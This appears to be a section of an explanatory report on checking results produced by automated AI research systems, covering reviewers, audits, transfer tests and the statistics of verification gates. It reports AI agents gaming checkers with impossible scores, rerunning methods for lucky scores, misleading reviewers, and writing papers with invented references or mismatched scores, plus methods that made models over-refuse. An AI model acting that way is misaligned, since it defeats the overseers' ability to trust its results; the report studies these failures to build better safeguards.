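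The test problem was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. Each search had a budget of 40 million tokens, and the reviewer was always GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a cheap model. Some searches also gave the generator a database of earlier attempts.

| Generator | Database | Candidates flagged | Best score with review | Best score without review |
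|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The last column leaves out scores above 3, which are impossible. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Without review, GPT-5.2-Codex produced programs that scored more than 10 billion.

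Review never raised the best score, although Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that it improves the search when the generator is the stronger model. It also used up tokens. Without the database, GPT-5.2-Codex produced 338 candidates with review and 452 without. Review kept the impossible scores out, but one line in the checker rejecting anything above 2.88 would have done the same without using tokens. A reviewer is more useful against an exploit with a plausible score, such as 2.64. With two runs per setting, the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

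The researchers did not measure how often the reviewer was wrong, so the flag rates are not error rates. The zeros are especially hard to interpret because the same model wrote and reviewed the code in those runs. That model probably did exploit the checker less, since it produced no impossible scores even without review. But if a model mistakes an exploit for a legitimate method when writing code, a second copy may make the same mistake when reviewing it.

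*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes three research systems that exploited the same gap in a checker. The task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of the text it had already processed. The checker compared the number of rows and characters, but not whether each value stayed in its own column. The three systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, independently produced programs that moved values between columns. Five language-model judgments, decided by majority, determined whether each program broke the rules. A majority flagged the first program, but only two judgments flagged the second and one flagged the third, so the second and third programs passed.

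A majority vote makes detection less likely when each judge is more likely than not to miss the exploit. If five independent judges each have a 30% chance of spotting it, a majority will spot it only 16% of the time, while at least one will spot it 83% of the time. It is therefore better for a person to review every candidate that at least one judge flags, provided that false alarms are rare enough for that person to check.

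A reviewer can also read how the generator arrived at its code. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods that make language models safer. Before training, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method. One monitor searched the code for forbidden data, and a second compared the code with the paper. Any edit to approved code required a new review. After each run, another monitor read the record of the agents' work, including their reasoning.

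That last monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The code was acceptable each time, so a reviewer looking at only one submission would have found nothing wrong. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer (the groups overlap). None of the 39 became a reported result, though one lucky rerun reached the top three. The agents and the monitors that approved their code all used Claude Opus 4.8, so the true share could be higher.

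### Rerunning the result and checking the paper

Many research systems also write a paper about what they found, and the paper can be wrong even if the program works. Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers from five systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer engineering, such as scheduling database transactions and reducing the cost of cloud transfers.

The audit had four parts:

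- **Scores.** The researchers reran each submitted program on the official checker and compared the result with the paper. They allowed a difference of 1%, or more if the checker's own results varied.
- **Rules.** Language models looked for code that exploited the checker or broke the task's rules.
- **References.** Software looked up every cited work in academic databases.
- **Methods.** Language models compared the method in the paper with the code. They accepted simplifications but not a different algorithm.

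| System | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke the rules | Invented references | Methods that match the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

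Across all five systems, 18 of 60 scores did not reproduce, 36 of 75 papers described a method that differed from the code, and 66 of 1,115 references (6%) were invented. The score check leaves out one of the five problems because its scores depend on the speed of the computer.

A score can fail to reproduce without being inflated. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them. AI Scientist-v2 had a more serious fault. In four of its seven failures, the paper reported the score of a program other than the one submitted. One submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper gave 25.39, which came from a side experiment. Another of the four papers reported a score that was too low.

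Automated research systems sometimes misread their own numbers. A paper by AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1, because the system had substituted an internal count for the benchmark score. The paper was internally consistent, so a reader without the code could have missed the error. In another paper, DeepScientist treated a cost as a score to maximise, which made the worst result look like the best.

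A paper can misdescribe its program even when its score reproduces. Almost all of DeepScientist's scores reproduced, but only a third of its papers matched their code. AutoResearchClaw wrote its papers without access to the program's logic. One paper introduced a scheduling algorithm called STAR, with a fast way to estimate costs and a compact way to detect conflicts. The submitted program used neither method, though its score was within 3% of the reported one.

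ScientistOne, Meng and colleagues' own system, tries to prevent such errors as it writes a paper. Each number in a draft carries a tag that points to a line in the experiment's log, and software compares the two. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 passed. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, as when the software read "80GB GPU" as an experimental result, and two to four were real errors. Descriptions are harder to check this way. In one paper, ScientistOne described the method as "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the program made no calls to a language model.

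The comparison between systems is less reliable than the examples. The researchers had to adapt the four competing systems to these problems, and AI Scientist-v2 was designed for machine-learning experiments. The researchers attribute most of its ten rule violations, and part of its low score for methods, to that mismatch. AutoResearchClaw's three invented references were all the same entry, a real paper listed under the wrong title.

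The totals probably understate the number of faults. People confirmed every failed score, rule violation and invented reference, but nobody estimated how many the audit missed. For example, the two programs that moved table values between columns count as clean in the table because they didn't receive a majority of flags. The reference check also tests only whether a cited work exists, not whether it supports the claim.

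### Trying the method in a new setting

Rerunning a program tests a result only in the setting where the search found it, and so does having a new agent rebuild the program from a short description, as Bertran and colleagues did. A claim that a method works generally also needs tests in other settings. Anthropic has published two studies in which AI agents developed training methods that researchers then tried in new settings.

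The more recent paper, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), covers ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score.

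The search score was the geometric mean of a method's results on three to five safety benchmarks. Each result was the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. Because the mean was geometric, a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

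Three further tests followed the search:

- **A held-out benchmark** tested the same behaviour with different material. The agents could not read it, because it was stored under a separate user account.
- **A behavioural audit** used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model being tested. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.
- **Larger models**, from 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, received the same training.

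The best methods closed between 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours. For the other two tests, the researchers chose the leading method with the best held-out score. These methods also worked on the larger models and improved the audit ratings in almost every comparison. The audit is the stronger evidence because nobody had used it to choose a method.

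These results show that the methods improved on the untrained model, but a higher search score did not always mean a safer model. On deception, the untrained model was rated 7.5 in the audit, where lower is better. A mid-ranked method was rated 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. A method near the bottom was rated 8.1, worse than no training, although its search score was above zero.

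The gains also depended on using several benchmarks. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on another prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). But it closed 69.4% on the benchmark the main study had held out, so a user who relied on that test alone would have accepted the method as general. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), there was almost no average improvement on benchmarks the agents had not used.

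The methods made the models worse at following instructions, which the automatic gate did not detect. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With 200 test prompts, the gate could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it passed each method. A drop in all ten cases, across five different models, is unlikely to be chance. Testing more prompts, or looking at the ten results together, would have made the drop easier to detect.

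In two longer searches on larger models, the search score came from the audit itself, so the agents could raise it by making the model refuse harmless requests. A separate gate rejected methods that did this. In one search, the best rejected method scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one, but it made the model refuse too often. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, close to the released model's 72%. This trial also used the audit as the search score, so it had no independent test.

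The earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had a much higher headline score but weaker evidence of transfer. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which makes many mistakes. The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

    (new model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

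On a task of judging which of two chat responses people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The test labels were hidden from the agents, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set was not held out from the search. Wen and colleagues report that the agents cheated in ways the researchers had not anticipated. Some used accidental patterns in the data to guess the right labels without solving the intended problem, and some tried different random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

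The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming problems. They could adjust only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics because it relied on predictions that the strong model made poorly for code. A third trial used one of the top methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original setting, to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they had not drawn good enough predictions from the model, so the method may still work at that scale, but this trial gives no evidence that it does.

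A transfer test should report how much of the original gain remains and whether the method still beats the starting point. It should be run in more than one new setting, varying whatever the method seems to depend on.

### What an expert has to judge

Some research questions have no benchmark that can settle them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the questions' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that agents can complete the engineering without producing research that experts accept.

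Automatic checks can confirm that a program runs and that its numbers match the log. An expert also has to judge whether the experiment answers the question, whether the comparison is fair and whether another explanation fits the results. These judgments require knowing what the field has already tried and which objections a result has to survive.

Automated reviewers can find some of these weaknesses. Meng and colleagues had one review their 75 papers, and it accepted nine. On a scale from 1 to 4, each system's papers averaged between 2.5 and 3.1 for clarity but between 1.1 and 2.3 for soundness. The reviewer's most common complaints were that papers did not compare their method with published ones, and that they measured a stand-in for performance without testing a complete system. The researchers warn that such reviewers can miss broken task rules and misread scores that take specialist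 knowledge to interpret.

A conclusion can be weak even when every number behind it is right. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested which parts of their system mattered by removing one at a time. Without web access, but with a saved review of the literature, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 23.3% for the full system. Software could trace both numbers to a log, but that wouldn't show that web access is harmful. Each figure came from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these two figures do, so the researchers call the comparison suggestive.

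Checking numbers also doesn't catch claims that overstate their scope. ScientistOne wrote three papers on the same load-balancing problem, and the automated reviewer gave them overall ratings of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute the low ratings of such papers partly to exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal", which contain no number to compare with a log. People overstate results too. The paper on Anthropic's August study describes its methods as "preserving general capability", although instruction-following fell in all ten cases. Chen, Wen and Kirchner write "largely preserving" in the online version, which is closer to the evidence.

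Expert attention is also scarce. In that study, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. One person would need months to read even the short papers for all 1,601 methods. Reading only the papers for the ten winners would take a few hours, but the reader would have to trust that the automatic gates ranked and rejected the others correctly. Software can check the references, match the numbers and rerun the code first, so that the expert can focus on the wording of the claim and the experiments meant to support it.

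## Deciding how many checks to use and how strict to make them

Each extra check takes computing or expert time and rejects some correct results. Whether another check is worth adding depends mainly on how many of the results that pass the existing checks are wrong.

### The share of accepted candidates that are right

Let p be the share of right candidates among all those the search submits, s the rate at which right candidates pass, and a the false-accept rate, the rate at which wrong candidates pass. Then:

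    share right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·a)

Suppose a search submits 10,000 candidates and 1% of them are right. The checker passes 95% of the right candidates and 1% of the wrong ones. The user could add a reviewer that passes 95% of the right candidates and, tested alone, 10% of the wrong ones.

| Gates | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 95 | 99 | 49% |
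| Checker and a reviewer with independent errors | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Checker and a reviewer that misses the same errors | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The reviewer passes wrong candidates ten times as often as the checker does, but it still removes nine tenths of the errors the checker misses if its mistakes are independent of the checker's. If it misses the same errors as the checker, its only effect is to reject about five correct candidates.

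Each independent gate multiplies the ratio of right to wrong candidates by s/a, which is 95 for the checker and 9.5 for the reviewer. On a harder problem, where only 1 candidate in 1,000 is right, only 47% of the candidates that pass both gates are right, so the user needs a third gate. The formula also applies to ordinary science. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) calculates that when a statistical test at the 5% level detects 80% of real effects, most significant findings are false if fewer than about 5.9% of the tested hypotheses are true.

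The number of candidates does not appear in the formula, so generating more does not raise the share. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that the accuracy of repeated attempts against imperfect tests therefore reaches a ceiling, whatever the budget. It also found that the best number of attempts is often below 10 when a false accept carries a penalty.

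The false-accept rate also depends on which model generates the candidates. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a much larger set of tests. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those by the stronger GPT-4o. A user who changes the generator should therefore measure the rate again, using wrong candidates from the new generator. Some of these candidates should come from late in a run, because a search learns to exploit the checker. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 wrong candidates with no false accepts.

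### Gates that share blind spots

Few pairs of gates are as independent as the reviewer in the middle row of the table. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

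    effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if r = 0 and as one vote if r = 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. People disagree on many of the items, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

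In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten openly available models amounted to 3.51 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Using different models makes errors less correlated, but not nearly enough to treat the models' votes as independent.

Extra votes can even make a gate worse. Iyengar used a pool of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judgment with a majority of nine raised the pass rate of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the pass rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio s/a fell slightly. The share of problems solved barely changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, a majority of nine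 cut the pass rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of problems solved by up to 4.8 percentage points. Most judges accepted the same wrong answers in mathematics but not in science. A user can find out which situation applies by testing the judges on a small labelled sample.

### What a mutation score measures

A user who has no real wrong candidates can use the mutation score instead, which is the share of planted faults (*mutants*) that a test suite catches. The score is easy to calculate, and a low score reveals gaps. But according to *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), it doesn't measure whether the checker is correct.

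*Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) describes an experiment in which an outsider exposed gaps in a suite of checks. The suite had passed code believed right and failed code believed wrong. The researchers then asked a reader who had not seen the test cases to specify ten new faults, and the suite caught five. It missed three because no test case triggered them, and two because they corrupted internal data that no check examined.

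A mutation score of 95% does not mean that a is 5%, because the mutants may be easier or harder to detect than the generator's mistakes, and a search will select for the mistakes that pass.

### An experiment on stricter checking

Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, tested whether stricter checks produce better discoveries. They preregistered the experiment, which means they fixed the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the main data.

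One task was to find rules for scheduling factory orders. The other was to decide how much computing work vehicles should send to roadside units, using the recorded routes of Beijing taxis. For each of 100 problem pairs per task (one problem for the search and one held out), a language model proposed 20 rules, and the researchers drew another 20 at random. They passed the same rules through three versions of the checker:

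- The loosest accepted any scheduling rule that ran, and any vehicle rule that met the deadlines.
- The middle version enforced all the constraints, such as energy limits and the capacity of each roadside unit.
- The strictest added a further test. For vehicles, it repeated the check with every radio connection as poor as the worst one in the problem.

Each version selected the rule with the best search score among those that passed, and the researchers tested that rule once on the held-out problem. They predicted that the model's advantage over the random rules would grow as the checks became stricter.

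| Result | Scheduling | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation scores, loosest to strictest | 0%, 1.7%, 10.9% | 34.8%, 35.5%, 36.1% |
| Model's held-out advantage, loosest to strictest | 0.28, 0.28, 0.38 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.06 |
| Pairs where the two looser versions chose the same rule | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Pairs where the strictest version chose a different rule from the middle one | 14 | 23 |
| Pairs where that different rule did better | 10 | 1 |

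The prediction failed on both tasks. The increase on the scheduling task could easily be chance (p = 0.11), and the advantage shrank on the vehicle task. In one vehicle pair, the strictest version rejected a rule that would have scored 0.524 on the held-out problem and promoted one that scored 0.

The search score explains the comparison between the two looser versions. An impossible schedule scored minus one billion, so it could not win unless every rule in the session was impossible. A gate that rejected impossible schedules was therefore redundant, as any gate is if the search score already penalises everything it rejects.

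The experiment is weak evidence against strict checking in general. The generator had only 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It chose weights for a fixed type of rule, so it had little opportunity to exploit the checker as a system that writes code can. The checker versions also differed very little in what they caught. Even the strictest rejected only 13 of 119 mutants in scheduling, though 100 of those mutants were random rules, some of which may have been good. A measure based on the model's advantage over random rules can't detect an improvement that both share. Measured directly, the held-out quality of the model's rules also changed little, by +0.10 for scheduling and −0.016 for vehicles.

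Chen and colleagues found a larger effect in an analysis they had not planned in advance. When they pooled the model's rules with the random ones, held-out quality in scheduling rose by 1.52, but the vehicle task showed no gain. The pool was also twice as large, so the variety of the rules may not explain the whole gain. Still, a gate can promote only candidates that the generator has proposed, so a search that produces few good candidates may benefit more from better proposals than from a stricter checker.

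Stricter checks can be worthwhile even if they only correct the score. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that repairing faulty tests removed the inflation in a model's score but added little real ability. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, report that the faulty tests had raised the training score by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy differed by only 0.20. A user who wants to publish the score needs the repair even if the candidates stay the same.

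### A checker that the search has hardly tried to beat

A checker with no known false accepts may be robust, or it may have influenced the search too little for its flaws to be exploited. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) distinguish these cases in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* by measuring how strongly a checker influences the search.

Their agent designs machine-learning programs and explains its choices, for example by claiming that a certain input matters. The checker removes that input, retrains the program and records how far accuracy falls. The checker's score is the average fall over all the agent's claims, so an agent could raise it by dropping its weaker claims and leaving the program as it was. The search maximises accuracy plus the checker's score times a weight λ. Lee and colleagues define the *pressure ratio* as:

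    average of (λ · checker's score) / standard deviation of accuracy

If the checker adds 0.001 on average while accuracy typically varies by 0.05, the ratio of the two is 0.02, and accuracy will almost entirely determine what the search selects. In the agent's normal configuration, the ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089. The lack of exploits there was not evidence of robustness, because the agent would have gained almost nothing by exploiting the checker.

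The researchers then ran four tests, which they call probes:

| Probe | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the checker's weight | Does the agent make fewer claims under pressure? | No clear fall, at ratios up to about 64 |
| Let the agent query the checker before it commits | Does the agent select claims that pass? | On a credit-risk task, the share of claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the held-out score fell from 0.034 to 0.016 |
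| Repeat the runs and count missing measurements | Does the checker give a usable signal? | It gave none in 0% to 9.3% of cases, depending on the task |
| Explain the scoring and ask for fewer claims | Can the agent exploit the average? | Claims fell by 18% to 35% on four of six tasks |

The last probe changes how to interpret the first, because it shows that the agent could make fewer claims but did not discover the advantage of doing so during the search. Lee and colleagues attribute this largely to the set-up, in which the feedback never mentioned the number of claims and each search had at most 38 proposals. A longer search, or one with more informative feedback, might find the exploit. The study covers one generator and six tasks. Special scoring rules for small programs may explain part of the fall on the credit-risk task.

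The ratio can mislead, because a checker that gave every candidate the same high score would have a high ratio without influencing the search. It therefore also helps to count how often the checker changes the final choice, as Lee and colleagues did. In the normal configuration it changed 5 of 18 choices, all between equally accurate programs, and at a weight of 5 it changed 14.

For the same reason, a user who moves a gate from the end of a search into the loop needs to measure its false accepts again.

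### The cost in rejected answers

Strict checks can also reject correct results, and these rejections don't appear in a list of accepted results. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how often this happens in four programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was wrong. The table covers only the kinds of rewriting that each program is supposed to handle.

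| Answer checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers that received a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text comparison | 95.2% | 100% |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, set for LaTeX (mathematical markup) | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, set for plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, which disagreed on about half of the answers. In the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. The program in the second row never rejected an equivalent answer that it could read. It therefore needs a better reader, while the others need better comparison rules. Counting its failures to read as rejections would hide that difference.

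Real models don't produce these rewrites equally often, so the table does not give false-reject rates for a real search. It does show how much a setting that few people report can matter. If s fell to 53.8% in the opening illustration, the checker would reject 46 of the 100 right candidates, and the share of right candidates among those accepted would fall from 49% to 35%.

A checker can reject many right answers and still accept wrong ones. The program in the second row allowed a relative error of 1 in 10,000, so it accepted all answers that were off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected them all below that.

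Replacing a fixed rule with a language model can introduce a worse kind of error, accepting wrong answers. In a test on 500 answers in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker made 52 false rejects and no false accepts, while a language model made 81 false rejects and 168 false accepts. The rule rejected 0.028672, for example, because the reference gave the same number as 448/15625. Converting both to fractions before comparing them would accept that answer without letting any wrong one through.

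### Adding a gate, tightening one or abstaining

A user can decide whether to add a gate by testing it on wrong candidates that have already passed the existing gates. The share it accepts is the value of a for that gate in the formula. A reviewer that catches 90% of all wrong candidates adds nothing if it catches none of the ones that pass the existing gates.

A different kind of test is most likely to catch the faults that existing tests miss. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that run in networked games, planted 67 faults in the communication between machines. The full test suite caught 65. Tests of single components and their connections missed 55 of those 65, and 51 of the 55 showed up only in tests that examined the game on a connected player's machine. More component tests of the same kind would probably have missed them too.

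Tightening an existing check makes sense when it already measures the right thing but allows too much error, as with the tolerance that accepted 10,001 for 10,000. A stricter threshold raises the share of right results only if a falls by a larger factor than s. Suppose that, in the opening illustration, it halves the checker's false-accept rate to 0.5% but lowers s from 95% to 60%. The share rises only from 49% to 55%, and the user loses 35 more right candidates. The independent reviewer raised the share to 90% and lost about five right candidates.

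The right threshold also depends on how many attempts the user can make. Iyengar studied an agent that repairs software and a language model that judges its repairs. With one attempt per problem, submitting only repairs that the judge rated above 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no other repair to submit when the judge rejected a good one. Iyengar's planning method used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. Similarly, a research system that produces hundreds of correct candidates can use a strict threshold, but one that may produce only a single discovery should keep its rejected candidates for a second look.

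A stricter test should also reflect the conditions the claim covers. In a later analysis of the vehicle task, the strictest checker lowered held-out quality when the roadside units used 4% of their capacity and raised it when they used 12% to 27%. Poor connections matter more when there is less capacity to spare.

The remaining choice is to abstain. If a right result is worth B and a false claim does harm C, accepting a candidate is worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds C/(B + C). If C is nine times B, the threshold is 90%, which the checker and the independent reviewer only just reach. Below the threshold, the user can record the candidate as unconfirmed and look for another check. Abstaining reduces coverage, as it did for the agreement rules in equation discovery, but it keeps a possible discovery available. A crash or timeout in the checker should also count as an abstention,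 since it gives no evidence that the candidate is wrong.
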